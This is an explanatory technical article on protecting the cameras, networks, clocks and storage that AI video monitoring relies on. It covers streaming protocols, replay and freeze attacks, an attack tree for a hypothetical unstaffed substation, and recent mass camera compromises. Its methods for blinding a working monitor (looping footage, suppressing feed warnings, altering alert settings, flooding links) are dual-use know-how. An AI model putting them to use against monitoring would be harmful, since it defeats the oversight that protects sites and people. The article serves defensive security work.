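# Securing the Cameras, Networks and Storage That AI Monitoring Depends On

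## How AI monitoring depends on cameras, networks and storage

AI monitoring uses software to watch video that people would otherwise have to watch. Railways, factories, power stations and private homes use it to detect intruders, vehicles parked where they should not be, or bags left on a platform. The model, the trained program that takes in images and returns a judgment such as "person present", is only one part of an AI perception system, although most discussion concerns it. The rest of the system delivers the images and acts on the result. It consists of the camera, its wiring and power supply, the network, the clocks, the storage, and the software that shows alerts to a guard. An infrastructure attack interferes with these parts and leaves the model alone.

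### One frame from lens to alert

A camera might be mounted above the strip of ground between two security fences, with an infrared lamp to light the strip at night. Some of that light returns through the lens, and the sensor's pixels collect it for a small fraction of a second. A processor in the camera turns the readings into a picture by suppressing noise and adjusting brightness, and it often prints the date and time in a corner, using the camera's own clock. The picture is reliable only if the lens has a clear view and the readings match the light that fell on the sensor, and ordinary image processing doesn't check either condition.

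Raw video is too bulky to send. *The Security of IP-based Video Surveillance Systems* (Kalbo, Mirsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a common arrangement in which the camera compresses video with H.264, a widely used format, and sends it as a stream of packets. The encoder stores one complete frame, followed by frames that record mostly what has changed, and together these form a group of pictures. Every later frame in the group depends on the complete one, so damage to that frame affects the rest. At 25 frames a second with a complete frame every 50, losing a packet from a complete frame can spoil two seconds of video. Heavy compression also discards detail, which can make a detector slower to raise an alarm.

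The packets then cross the network to the recorder, the device or program that receives and stores camera streams. The recorder files them under the camera name an installer assigned to that connection, so the name is correct only if the connection carries video from that camera. The recorder may also pass a copy to the computer that runs the model. Next, a decoder rebuilds the frames. If data is missing, many decoders fill the gap with the last good picture.

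The model receives an array of pixel values with no record of how they got there. It returns scores for the array, and a rule turns the scores into an alert, such as "a person inside the fence line between 22:00 and 06:00". The alert appears in the management software, the program operators use to configure cameras, view video and receive alerts. The guard reads the alert as a fact about the site, though the model has only processed the array.

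### The streaming protocols

Cameras and recorders communicate mainly through two protocols. One of them, RTSP (the Real-Time Streaming Protocol), sets up and controls a session. *Real-Time Streaming Protocol Version 2.0* (Schulzrinne, Rao et al., 2016) describes it as a "network remote control". The recorder requests a description of the available streams, sets one up, plays it, and later pauses or ends it. Because the same commands work for live feeds and stored clips, a session that opens correctly does not show that the video is live.

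The Real-time Transport Protocol (RTP) carries the video itself. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the Internet's technical standards, issued the current version in 2003 as *RTP*. Each packet has a sequence number, which lets the receiver notice gaps and restore the order, and a timestamp showing when the data was sampled. RTP does not guarantee delivery, and a receiver cannot tell whether any packets went missing after the last one that arrived. At this level, a camera that has stopped sending therefore looks the same as one that somebody has cut off.

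The timestamps alone do not give the time of day. They start from a random value and count the ticks of a media clock, which is enough only to space out the frames of one stream. The sender gives the date and time separately, in periodic reports sent through a companion protocol, RTCP, and may set that field to zero if it has no clock. When a device sends stored footage, the timestamps normally reflect when the footage is presented rather than when it was filmed. This suits film streaming, but it means that security footage recorded last Tuesday and sent tonight will normally carry tonight's time, in full compliance with the standard.

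RTP leaves authentication and integrity to other layers. Baugher, McGrew and colleagues (2004), in *The Secure Real-time Transport Protocol (SRTP)*, supply them. The two ends share secret keys. The sender encrypts the video and attaches to each packet a short authentication tag, which it computes with a key from both the header and the contents, so a packet that somebody has altered on the way fails the check. The receiver also keeps a list of recent packet numbers and discards repeats. Because the sequence number has only 16 bits and returns to zero after 65,535, which a busy video stream can reach within minutes, both ends count the rollovers and work with a longer index:

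i = 2¹⁶ × ROC + SEQ

ROC is the number of rollovers so far and SEQ is the number in the packet header. An old packet does not become acceptable again when its sequence number repeats. TLS (Transport Layer Security), which also protects ordinary secure websites, similarly protects the RTSP control messages.

SRTP protects video streams well, but it has limits. Encryption and authentication are separate options, so an operator can encrypt a stream and still leave it open to tampering. If several devices share a key, a valid authentication tag shows only that one of them sent the packet. The protection also ends at the receiver, so if a recorder decrypts the video and forwards it unencrypted, the video is unprotected for the rest of its route. The replay check detects repeated packets but not repeated footage, so a device with a valid key can send last week's video in new packets with valid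 tags.

*Leveraging Operational Technology and the Internet of Things to Attack Smart Buildings* (dos Santos, Dagrada and Costante, 2019) reports that the secure variants were "rarely used in real-world deployments". This is a seven-year-old impression from practitioners who had worked with large corporate surveillance networks, not a count. RTSP 2.0 requires both ends to support TLS, but they may not use it, and version 1 was still more widely used in 2019. A system's running configuration is therefore a better guide to its security than its data sheet.

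### Where the model runs

So far, this section has assumed that the model runs on a separate computer near the recorder. *A Survey on Video Analytics in Cloud-Edge-Terminal Collaborative Systems* (2025) covers designs that instead divide the work between the camera, nearby machines and a remote data center. Moving the model changes which parts of the system must work correctly for its output to be reliable.

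A model inside the camera analyzes the picture before it crosses any network, so replaying old packets to the recorder does not affect the model. Its alert still has to cross the network, though, and an attacker who blocks the alert stops the alarm just as blocking the video would. An attacker who takes over the camera controls the picture, the model and the alert. Even when the camera raises a correct alarm, an attacker can lead the guard to dismiss it by making the recorder show looped footage of an empty strip when the guard checks the video.

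When the model runs on a local server, video passes through the whole chain from lens to decoder before reaching the model. One server usually handles many cameras, so it can compare their footage, but overloading it can stop monitoring across the entire site.

A cloud service also depends on the site's Internet connection and the provider's own systems. Bandwidth is the main constraint, and *A Survey on Efficiency Optimization Techniques for DNN-based Video Analytics* (2025) describes filtering and compressing video on site before upload. Some systems also run part of the neural network locally and send its intermediate values instead of video. Both approaches create security problems. With filtering, a site sends little or no data when nothing is happening, so a failed feed can look like an inactive scene unless the site also sends a regular signal that the feed is working. With intermediate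 values, a person has no video to review, and any check on the original video has to happen before the local part of the network runs.

### Four failures of a detector that works

Suppose somebody climbs a fence at 02:14. The model monitoring the fence strip makes no errors, so it reports a person when, and only when, a frame contains one.

An attacker can stop video frames from arriving. In a laboratory, dos Santos and colleagues did this with one network camera and an open-source recording program. By dropping or altering control messages, they kept the recorder from opening a session, and they could also end a session already running. The model then receives nothing, so it reports nobody. If the system's only output is an alert when it finds a person, the guard's screen looks the same as it does on an uneventful night. *Availability* means that video arrives, and the system processes it,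 when it is needed. An attack that takes this away is a denial of service.

A screen showing old frames is worse than a blank one because the system appears to be working. In the same laboratory, dos Santos and colleagues carried out a replay attack by interrupting the session and supplying earlier footage when the recorder tried to reconnect. The monitor showed the recording while something else happened in front of the lens. Flooding the recorder with packets sometimes had a related effect by accident, leaving a frozen image on the screen. The setup was small and assumed an attacker already connected to the building's network, but the attacks relied on weaknesses in the protocols rather than faults in a particular product, so the result should carry over to other unprotected streams. Replayed video lacks *freshness*, which means showing the present moment to within a delay the designer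 has stated. The designer has to choose that delay because all video arrives slightly late.

Altered frames are current but wrong. Someone between the camera and the recorder might edit the climber out, or electrical interference might smear the part of the picture where the climber is. *Integrity* means that nobody and nothing has changed the video since a stated point, such as the moment the camera signed it. It does not cover changes made before that point. *Authenticity* means that the video comes from the camera it is said to come from. Unedited video lacks authenticity if it comes from somewhere else, perhaps a similar camera over a similar fence. This happened in one of the flooding tests, when the recorder displayed the stream from the attacker's machine.

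Frames can also carry the wrong time. Suppose the model detects the climber at 02:14, but the camera's clock is nine hours fast. The frame is stamped 11:14, and because the alert rule applies only at night, no alert goes out. A smaller error is harder to notice. If the clock is forty minutes slow, the alert goes out stamped 01:34, and an investigator compares it with the wrong part of the door log. Misdating doesn't correspond to a single security property. If somebody changes the time after the camera has signed the video, integrity has failed. If the camera's clock was wrong from the start, the video is authentic and intact but its date is false, and any freshness check that relies on that date is useless.

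Kalbo and colleagues use the coarser division customary in computer security and count frozen and looped video as violations of integrity. For video, it is useful to treat freshness separately from integrity because the defenses differ. Looped footage can come from the right camera with every pixel unaltered, and the digital signature the camera made at the time of recording will still verify when the footage is replayed.

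### How this differs from an adversarial example

Research on attacking AI has mostly looked at the model. In the usual narrow sense, an adversarial example is an input altered to make a model produce the wrong output. For example, an intruder wears a printed pattern that makes the detector classify him as background, even though the picture is current and genuine. In the four failures above, the model's output is correct for every frame it receives.

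Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked whether real attackers would bother with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Researchers had shown that carefully designed stickers could make a vision model misread a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues replied that knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. They warned that if an attacker can succeed without making the model mislabel anything, studying mislabeling may miss what matters for that system's security. Their warning applies to AI monitoring because an attacker who loops a camera feed can hide what is happening even if the model labels every frame correctly.

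Fooling the model with a printed pattern or a disguise requires no access to the cable, the network or the power supply, so it may be easier than attacking the infrastructure on a site where that is well protected. An attacker who can alter frames in transit could also combine the two methods by adding a disturbance designed to confuse the model. The two still need different defenses, because training a model to resist unusual patterns does not stop an attacker from replaying old footage, and a person wearing such a pattern can still fool the model when every packet is authenticated.

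### Why test accuracy leaves this out

Vendors describe detectors by their accuracy on a test set, a collection of clips for which people have already recorded the right answers. The Home Office's *The i-LIDS User Guide* (2011) documents a British government benchmark that included the very scene above, a strip between two fences. Staff played a private set of recordings into each product as a video signal. The product had ten seconds to raise an alarm after an event began. The score combined recall r, the share of real events it caught, with precision p, the share of its alarms that were real:

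F1 = (α + 1) r p / (r + α p)

A larger α gives more weight to catching events and less to avoiding false alarms. The test measured detection carefully, but it worked the same way as a replay attack, except that everyone involved had consented. Staff played old footage into the video input, and the product earned marks for treating it as live. A product that recognized the footage as old and returned no result would have failed. The signal also broke off whenever staff changed tapes, but products earned no credit for detecting these breaks.

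Some arithmetic shows how little a better score buys. Let q be the probability that, when an intruder appears, the feed really shows the scene as it is now. Let φ be the chance that the detector raises an alarm on whatever it receives otherwise. Then

P(alarm | intruder) = q r + (1 − q) φ

When an attacker replaces the feed with looped footage of an empty strip, the probability φ that the system raises an alarm is close to zero. If the system detects intruders on genuine footage with probability r = 0.99, and the feed is genuine during half of intrusions (q = 0.5), it catches 49.5 percent of intruders. Raising r to 0.999 increases that only to 49.95 percent. A better model may even lower φ, because it raises fewer false alarms on empty footage. The benchmark measures r but not q. Uptime records are also a poor guide to q, since an attacker chooses when the feed fails.

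Separate schemes have tested how well video analytics work and how well security products resist cyberattack. BRE Group's *CPNI Video Analytics Scheme* page reports that the i-LIDS program for video analytics has shut down, with consultation on a replacement due to run until April 2025. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the British agency that advises on protecting important sites, runs a cyber assurance scheme for physical security products. NPSA's *CAPSS CSE Buyers Guide* states that this scheme covers a product's resistance to cyberattack, not whether the product does its job. A buyer who wants to know what a detector reports when its video feed freezes will probably have to request that test specifically.

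## Deciding what the system must guarantee and who might attack it

A buyer has to decide what counts as passing a frozen-feed test before asking for one. A useful guarantee might be that when a person is inside the fence, the operator gets either an alert within 10 seconds or a warning not to rely on that camera. A tester can check this by having a colleague climb the fence and timing the response, first with the camera working normally and then while someone interferes with it.

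### An example site

A hypothetical electricity substation has 12 cameras and no staff on site. Eight cameras cover the ground inside the perimeter fence, two cover the gate and the control building's door, and two cover the transformers. Each camera uses a single cable for video and power, connected to the same network switch in the control building. One server there runs the AI model, with the recorder beside it, and a single electrical circuit feeds all this equipment. Alerts travel over an encrypted Internet link to a control room an hour's drive away, where one operator handles many sites. Maintenance crews visit a few times a month, and the installer can log in remotely. This starting design lacks the protections that a finished one would need.

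### Turning the promise into a test

"A person inside the fence" needs a definition. Lohani, Crispim-Junior and colleagues (2022), in *Perimeter Intrusion Detection by Video Surveillance*, offer one because they found earlier definitions vague. The site owner chooses an area S of the picture, the protected hours T and a set C of forbidden kinds of object. Object i is intruding at time t when

cᵢ ∈ C, t ∈ T, gᵢ(t) ∈ S, and gᵢ is changing

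Here cᵢ is the kind of object and gᵢ(t) is the center of a box around it. Since nobody can list every possible intruder, the paper suggests listing what is allowed, such as small animals, and forbidding everything else. Under the last condition, somebody who climbs in and stands still no longer counts as an intruder, so the substation's owner would do better to drop that condition.

The ten-second limit matches the Home Office benchmark, which read each product's alarm from a relay, a switch on the equipment. At the substation the alert still has to cross the Internet link, so the clock should stop only when the alert appears on the operator's screen. Under the benchmark's rules, an alarm at eleven seconds counted as both a miss and a false alarm. Lohani and colleagues object that an operator who checked the clip would see a real intruder. A test report should record such an alert as late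 rather than false.

The benchmark also ignored the first five minutes of each recording, which gave products time to adjust to the scene. Many real systems also need time to adjust when they start up, though less than five minutes. An attacker who can restart a camera could cross the fence during that time, so the operator needs a warning until the model is ready.

A stream that has not passed all its authenticity, integrity and freshness checks is an *unverified feed*, and it cannot support a finding that nothing happened. A product could satisfy this half of the guarantee by marking every camera unverified all the time, so the guarantee must also limit the *false alarm rate*, how often a check reports an attack when there is none. Checking 12 cameras every ten seconds produces 103,680 decisions a day. If one in 10,000 is wrong, the operator gets about ten baseless warnings a day from this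 site alone and will probably start ignoring them.

A full guarantee for the substation might be:

- On a good feed, at least 95 percent of people who enter the protected area trigger an alert on the operator's screen within 10 seconds.
- When a feed is missing, old, altered or from the wrong camera, the operator's screen marks it unverified within 10 seconds.
- Each camera produces at most one false "unverified" warning a month.
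- These limits apply to attackers with the kinds of access that the owner has listed.

The owner chooses the numbers, but they determine how much testing is necessary. Even if the system catches all of 59 staged entries, the tester can be only 95 percent confident that it catches at least 95 percent of such entries (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). The owner will probably have to stage them, because distribution of the Home Office's test footage ended in November 2014, according to the download page for its *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS) User Guide* (2011). The second limit needs a separate test for each kind of attack, because catching 59 cut cables is not evidence that the system would catch replayed video.

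### Attackers by what they can reach

An owner can rarely predict who will attack or why, but can work out what each kind of person is able to reach.

An attacker with only Internet access can try to get in through the installer's remote login or the equipment at the end of the encrypted link. Factory passwords may be enough. The Mirai malware spread through cameras and recorders by trying 62 common logins. An attacker on the local network, perhaps using a hidden device connected to the switch, can also intercept and replace video.

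A person who can reach a camera or its cable can cover the lens, cut the cable or connect other equipment to it. Because the cable leads to the switch, it may also give them access to the local network. Someone who reaches the power circuit can shut down all 12 cameras and the server that would have raised the alarm.

Insiders already have valid logins, so a technician can change the alert hours or mute a camera without breaking in. A supplier, or someone who has infiltrated one, can add a hidden function to a camera before it reaches the owner.

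### How two surveys classify attacks

In *Security of CCTV and Video Surveillance Systems*, Costin (2016) collected published vulnerabilities, conference talks and news reports, and described each attack by seven criteria: the attack surface, the type of attack, the type of attacker, the components affected, the difficulty of the attack, the countermeasure and the difficulty of the countermeasure. The table of attacks can serve as a checklist for a particular site. Its difficulty ratings are rough, but they show where defense is harder than attack. Costin rates weak passwords as easy both to exploit and to fix, but rates overloading a camera or recorder as easy to do and complex to prevent. Costin argues that even a one-minute outage matters, because a bank robbery can be over that quickly.

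Kalbo and colleagues organize their survey around attack routes, each starting with a hacker, a malicious device on the network or an insider. The attacker takes one or more of 12 kinds of action, and each success brings a new capability, such as extra login rights, until the attacker reaches a goal. Each goal is a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The guarantee above does not mention confidentiality, but it matters because an attacker who can watch the feeds can learn when crews visit and collect footage to replay.

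For their survey, Kalbo and colleagues had two penetration testers carry out nine attacks on two commercial systems. In one of their example attack routes, the attacker disables cameras that send video over an encrypted link. The attacker can pose as a repairman, hide a small computer on the network and control it from the parking lot, or can flood the link's gateway with traffic from anywhere on the Internet. The researchers confirmed that flooding the gateway disconnects every camera behind it. At the substation, the AI server is on the same side of the link as the cameras, so flooding would block the server's alerts but not the video it receives.

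The two surveys divide attackers differently:

| Access | Costin | Kalbo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | Remote network attacker | Hacker |
| Local network | Local network attacker | Nearby hacker or malicious device |
| Camera or cable | Attacker on site, in line of sight or within radio range | Hacker with physical access |
| Power circuit | No separate type | No separate type |
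| Insider | No separate type | Insider |
| Supplier | No separate type, though the text describes cameras sold with malware | An action that can produce a malicious device |

The lack of a power category matters at a site where one breaker can shut everything down. Costin's line-of-sight category is a useful addition because someone outside the fence can dazzle a camera's lens without touching it.

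Kalbo and colleagues expect an intruder to prefer looped or frozen video to an outage, because an outage draws attention. That seems right where feeds rarely fail, but at a remote site that loses cameras in every storm, another outage may not worry anyone.

The figures in both surveys are out of date. Costin found more than 2.2 million surveillance systems exposed to the Internet, and Kalbo and colleagues later found over 1 million cameras and 125,000 servers. They used different searches, so the two counts don't show a trend. Costin's figure for systems still using default passwords, about 40 percent, comes from a 2010 scan. Kalbo and colleagues also list attacks on AI models as an emerging threat, which specialized surveys now cover. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), for example, covers ways to evade person detection and tracking, including on systems that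 combine visible and infrared cameras.

The categories have lasted better. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) links each attack to its entry point, the attacker's capability, the affected component and the effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. This nearly combines the two older schemes.

### The substation's attack tree

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) gives a way to find the easiest attack, which a list of attackers does not show. It puts the attacker's goal at the top of a diagram and repeatedly splits it into smaller steps. Where the steps are alternatives, the attacker needs only one, so the cost is that of the cheapest. Where the attacker must complete every step, the costs add up.

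At the substation, the attacker's goal is to have a person inside the fence while the operator receives neither an alert nor a warning within 10 seconds. Any one of five branches achieves it:

- Hide the person from the model
  - Wear a disguise or pattern that the model misreads, *or*
  - Cover, turn or dazzle the camera *and* prevent a warning about the picture
- Stop the video
  - Flood the network, cut the cable or switch off the power, *and*
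  - Prevent a warning about the lost feed
- Replace the video
  - Gain control of the cable, network or recorder, *and*
  - Obtain earlier footage of the same view, *and*
  - Switch to it without triggering a warning
- Make the system discard a correct detection
  - Change the clock or the alert hours, *or*
  - Mute the camera with a valid login
- Keep the operator from acting on an alert
  - Block the Internet link *and* prevent a warning that the site has gone silent, *or*
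  - Cause so many false alarms that the operator dismisses the real one

Deleting recordings afterward is a separate goal and needs its own tree.

Several branches include preventing a warning, which takes no effort if the system doesn't give any. Suppose, using invented figures, that switching off the power takes one day of preparation, replaying video takes 15, designing a pattern that fools the model takes 20, and the other branches take longer. A better model might raise the time for the pattern to 200 days, but the quickest attack would still take one. Schneier compares strengthening one already strong part to planting an enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it. If the owner instead adds a battery-powered warning that takes 12 days to defeat, the power attack takes 13 days and is still the quickest. Making the power attack harder helps only until it takes 15 days,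 because beyond that the attacker can replay video sooner.

The owner can redraw the tree for each kind of attacker by removing the steps that person cannot take. An attacker who has only Internet access cannot cut a cable, for instance, while an insider may be able to mute a camera without spending anything. The tree's main weakness is that it contains only the attacks somebody has thought of. Schneier recommends giving it to another person to extend, several times over some months if necessary.

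### Better recall or a better feed

Suppose the model has 95 percent recall on live video and the feed is live 90 percent of the time. If the model raises no alarms on a dead or outdated feed, the earlier formula for the chance of an alarm reduces to a product:

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, or 85.5 percent

Raising the model's recall to 99 percent would detect 0.99 × 0.90, or 89.1 percent, of intruders. Raising feed reliability to 99 percent instead would detect 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94.1 percent. Improving the feed helps more because feed failures accounted for 10 of the original 14.5 percentage points of missed intruders, and model errors for the other 4.5. At a site whose feeds are already live 99.9 percent of the time, improving the model would help more.

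Warning the operator about bad feeds can help about as much as repairing them. If the system flags 90 percent of bad feeds in time, it meets its guarantee in 94.5 percent of intrusions (0.855 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.945), without any improvement in the feeds. The operator still has to respond to the warning, perhaps by sending someone to look.

These calculations use the feed's overall reliability, which works only for random faults, such as a worn connector, that are no more likely during an intrusion than at any other time. An attacker may disable the feed first, so a feed that is live 99 percent of the year may be down during all of that person's visits.

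Against such a person, the useful figure is the system's performance on its weakest route. If dₖ is the chance that the operator gets an alert or warning when the attacker uses route k, and A is the set of routes open to that attacker, the figure is

D = min dₖ, for k in A

For example, the system might respond in time to 94.5 percent of people who simply climb in, 70 percent of those in disguise, 40 percent of those who cut the power and 5 percent of those who replay video. An attacker who knows these figures and can use all four routes will choose replay. Better recall would improve the first figure and perhaps the second, but D would stay at 5 percent.

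This minimum can be too pessimistic. Attackers do not know every figure and may choose badly, and many trespassers will just climb the fence. The multiplied figure is the right one for those trespassers and for planning maintenance, but it is misleading as evidence of security. If one intruder in ten can replay video and the rest climb the fence, the system still responds to about 85.6 percent of intruders, but it has almost no defense against the one in ten, who may be planning sabotage.

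## Closing remote access to cameras, recorders and management software

Anyone who gets the installer's remote login for the example substation can complete steps in several branches of the attack tree without visiting the site. That login might be enough to turn a camera, collect footage to replay, change the alert hours and mute an alarm.

### How changed settings blind a working model

The protected area, protected hours and forbidden objects that define an intrusion are stored settings, so anyone who can edit them can stop an entry from counting as an intrusion. The settings that control the picture also matter.

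| Setting | Possible change | Effect on AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| View | Turn or zoom the camera away from the fence | The model analyzes the wrong ground |
| Resolution | Reduce it | Distant people become too small to detect |
| Frame rate | Reduce it | A person appears in too few frames |
| Privacy mask (a patch that hides part of the picture) | Extend it over the fence | The model receives blank pixels there |
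| Detection zone | Shrink or move it | The system ignores people outside the zone |
| Alert rule | Change the hours, object types or required score | The system discards correct detections |

Small changes can be enough. A person's height in the picture, in pixels, is roughly

h = N × H / V

where N is the number of pixel rows, H is the person's height and V is the height of the scene that the picture covers at that distance. If V is 18 meters, a person 1.8 meters tall fills 108 of 1,080 rows. At 360 rows the same person fills only 36, and a detector that needs 50 will miss everyone at that distance. Frame rate works similarly. Somebody who crosses a strip in two seconds appears in 20 frames at 10 frames a second, but in only about two at one frame a second. If the alert rule waits for three frames to avoid false alarms, it will probably never raise one.

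An intruder can change a camera's settings without affecting the authenticity, integrity or freshness of its feed. If the intruder turns the camera toward the road, the feed can pass every check and no longer show the fence, so the system also has to check the camera's settings.

### Guessed and reused passwords

Factory passwords, which the Mirai malware exploited, still give attackers an easy way in. Alec Jaffe, an intern at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the Internet, recorded an attack that took less than two seconds to connect and log in with such a password. That is fast enough for attackers to try factory passwords on every address they find.

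*Operation CameraSwarm* (2026), by the security firm Hunt.io, describes how one operator took over about 14,530 devices made by Dahua, a large Chinese camera manufacturer, between June 17 and July 22, 2026. The operator got into 12,324 of them, or 85 percent, by guessing passwords. The total is the sum of the counts for three ways of getting in, so it may count some devices twice. Hunt.io could reconstruct the campaign because the operator had left the server's files open to the public.

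Guessing usually failed. In three attempts one evening on the same list of about 55,000 addresses, the operator's success rates were zero, 0.044 percent and 0.38 percent, though the last still amounts to about 200 devices.

A password that looks strong can also be unsafe if it is reused. The operator's list included an unusual password that opened 11 separate devices, and Hunt.io suspects that one installer had used it for many customers. If the substation's installer does the same, a break-in at another customer's site could expose the substation.

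A camera's administrator password usually gives control of its view, resolution, frame rate and privacy masks. If the AI model runs inside the camera, the password may also give control of the detection zones and alert rules.

### Unpatched firmware

In the CameraSwarm campaign, 1,923 cameras had firmware (the software built into a device) with flaws that became public in 2021. The firmware accepted the information a connecting program sent about itself without verifying it and skipped the password check, so even a strong password did not protect the camera.

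The operator's tool then added a hidden account to each of these cameras. According to *Operation CameraSwarm*, that account survives an administrator password change and, on most firmware versions, a factory reset. An owner who takes either step after a break-in may wrongly conclude that the intruder has gone. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Compromise More Than 14,500 Dahua Cameras in 35-Day CameraSwarm Campaign* advises owners to look for and remove the account as well as update the firmware.

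Such flaws affect cameras from more than one manufacturer and country. ThaiCERT's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Warns of Critical Vulnerability* (2026) relays a US government warning that a missing login check in Honeywell cameras let outsiders take over accounts and watch live video.

An intruder who bypasses the login gets the same control as one who has the password. A flaw that lets an intruder run programs on the camera is worse, because the intruder could replace frames before the camera analyzes, signs or sends them. 24 Канал's *Кто-то массово взламывает веб-камеры в Украине* (2026) reports that attackers have been trying to exploit a long-known flaw of this kind on Hikvision cameras in Ukraine since September 2026.

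### Exposed management software

An attacker who breaks into the management software can affect the zones, schedules and alerts of a whole site, rather than the view from one camera. Owners sometimes make the software's login page reachable from the Internet so that staff can work remotely.

In *Compromised camera management software gives attackers a way into corporate networks*, Zeljka Zorz (2026) reported in October that the security firm Huntress had traced several break-ins in September and October to one such program. The attackers used it to install malware that let them control the computer remotely. Huntress could not confidently identify the product, and because it found no logs from the program, it could not work out how the attackers got in. Missing logs would also make it hard to tell whether an intruder had changed an alert rule.

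A second series of intrusions followed in November. *Unpatched GeoVision camera software gave cryptojackers a side door into 13 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who entered through software from GeoVision, a Taiwanese surveillance company, and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. Huntress checked a sample of the computers and found a version of the software from April 2024. GeoVision had warned in April 2026 of three flaws in that version that attackers could use without logging in. Huntress thinks the attackers most likely used one of these flaws but has not established which.

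These attackers apparently wanted processing power, not video. They could still harm AI monitoring by accident, because a mining program on the computer that decodes video or runs the model would take processing power from those tasks and might delay alerts past the ten-second limit.

Equipment that adds AI to a camera system needs updates too. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Ubiquiti security advisory (AV26-850)* (2026) lists critical flaws in products that include Ubiquiti's video management software and its AI Key, an add-on that analyzes video.

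### Cloud services that reach behind a firewall

A site's router normally rejects connections that start outside. SecurityInfoWatch's *Hunt.io Research Highlights Remote Access Risks for IP Camera Deployments* (2026) discusses two ways around this. With port forwarding, the owner sets the router to accept certain outside connections, which exposes the device to the whole Internet. With a manufacturer's cloud service, often called P2P, the camera connects outward to the manufacturer's server and registers under its serial number. The owner's phone looks up that number on the server, which links the phone to the camera. The firewall allows this because the camera made the first connection.

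In late October 2026 CERT-UA, Ukraine's national computer emergency team, warned that intruders were using this second route to reach Dahua cameras and recorders. The fullest account is *CERT-UA попереджає про злам камер Dahua через хмарний доступ* (2026), in the Ukrainian computer magazine Компьютерное Обозрение. The intruders viewed video, changed device settings and created accounts. On some devices they left text over the picture, but CERT-UA cautioned that the absence of such text does not rule out a break-in.

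The intruders probably found the devices by guessing serial numbers. All units in a model family share the first part of the number, and the rest is a nearly sequential five-digit hexadecimal counter, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack Dahua IP Cameras in Ukraine Using P2P Access* (2026). The service did not limit the number of attempts, so at an assumed 100 guesses a second, trying all 16⁵ (1,048,576) possible values would take about three hours.

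A serial number identifies a camera but doesn't prove that the person using it is allowed to connect. In CERT-UA's account, the intruders still had to guess a password or use an old firmware flaw, including the two from 2021. Hunt.io's evidence is more worrying because the CameraSwarm operator reached 283 cameras by serial number, mostly without any password. According to a note in the operator's code, 89.4 percent of active serial numbers required no login. That figure comes from the attacker's own testing, so it is a poor guide to Dahua cameras in general.

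*Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that CERT-UA did not disclose how many devices the intruders had reached, when they did so, or who they were. The methods resemble those of the CameraSwarm campaign, but nobody has established a connection.

### What these cases say about AI monitoring

The 2026 cases show that outsiders can take control of large numbers of cameras and change their settings. None of the reports describes an intruder using that control to defeat an AI monitor.

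The closest case is one that Ukraine's security service reported in January 2024. It said that Russian intelligence had taken over two cameras on residential buildings in Kyiv, changed their viewing angles and streamed the video to YouTube. Antoniuk writes that the purpose was to watch air defenses and critical infrastructure. If a model had been monitoring the parking areas those cameras originally covered, it would have stopped receiving video of them.

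Many of these intruders want to watch through the cameras, so they have a reason to keep the picture clear. The CameraSwarm tool discarded snapshots that were dark and featureless. Security Management's *Joint Advisory Warns of Russian Campaign* describes Russian military intelligence breaking into the cameras of Western logistics and technology companies, and Hive Pro (2026) reports attempts by Iran-linked groups on cameras across the Middle East. A burglar or saboteur would have other aims. Tampering with an AI monitor might also go unreported, because an owner who never received an alert has little reason to investigate. Although these cases are good evidence that intruders can get access, we can't infer much from them about how often anyone uses it against AI.

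### List the equipment and remove cloud access

Before securing the site, the owner should list what is there. For each of the substation's 16 devices, from the cameras to the Internet gateway, the list should give the model, firmware version, end of manufacturer support, accounts and every route for remote access. It should also include the management software. Compiling the list might take a technician a day, or longer if records are missing. In *AI will not fix a governance problem in your camera estate*, Mirko Zorz (2026) interviewed a Hikvision Europe representative about sites where the installer has gone and nobody has the administrator's login. The list goes out of date whenever a device is replaced, and it will not include a device that an attacker has hidden.

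Next, the owner should turn off any cloud service the site does not need and block it at the firewall, in case an update turns it back on. For remote work, CERT-UA recommends a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection with its own login, and advises limiting it to approved addresses. A VPN takes some setup and makes logging in less convenient for the installer. The VPN equipment also becomes a target and needs its own updates. If the AI model runs in the manufacturer's cloud, the owner cannot cut that connection without losing the monitoring.

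### Separate the passwords and the networks

Every device needs its own random password, and every person needs an individual account. The AI server should connect to the cameras with an account that can view video but not change settings, so that someone who steals the server's password cannot use it to turn a camera. Setting this up at the substation probably takes a few hours, and it also requires a secure place to keep the passwords and a plan in case they are lost. Unique passwords limit the damage from one leak but do not protect against firmware that skips the password check.

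Cameras should also have a separate network, with a firewall that lets them contact only the recorder, the AI server and a clock source. Blocking outbound connections is essential because cloud access begins when the camera makes one. If the existing switch can divide a network, the main expense is setting up and maintaining the rules. Otherwise the owner needs a new switch.

The separation is never complete, since the recorder and the server have to communicate with both the cameras and the control room. Cal-CSIC's *Multiple Vulnerabilities Impacting Wide Range of Ubiquiti Products* (2026) describes a flaw through which someone with network access and limited rights could gain more control of the video management system. An intruder can also reach the recorder through a camera. One of the CameraSwarm tools collected the passwords that cameras had stored for connecting to recorders. Separation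 also does not stop a flood of traffic from inside the camera network.

### Signed firmware and patching deadlines

With signed firmware, the manufacturer adds a digital signature to each update, and the camera rejects any update whose signature is invalid. Some cameras repeat the check every time they start. These checks keep an intruder from permanently installing altered firmware that, for example, replays old frames. A camera without signed firmware usually cannot gain it later, so the owner may have to buy a new one.

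A valid signature shows that the firmware came from the manufacturer, but the firmware may still have flaws. The camera should therefore also refuse older signed versions, or an intruder could reinstall one with a known flaw. A signature also does not protect against a dishonest manufacturer. NÚKIB (2025), the Czech cybersecurity agency, considers camera systems from Chinese manufacturers the greatest supplier risk, partly because of cameras around strategic sites.

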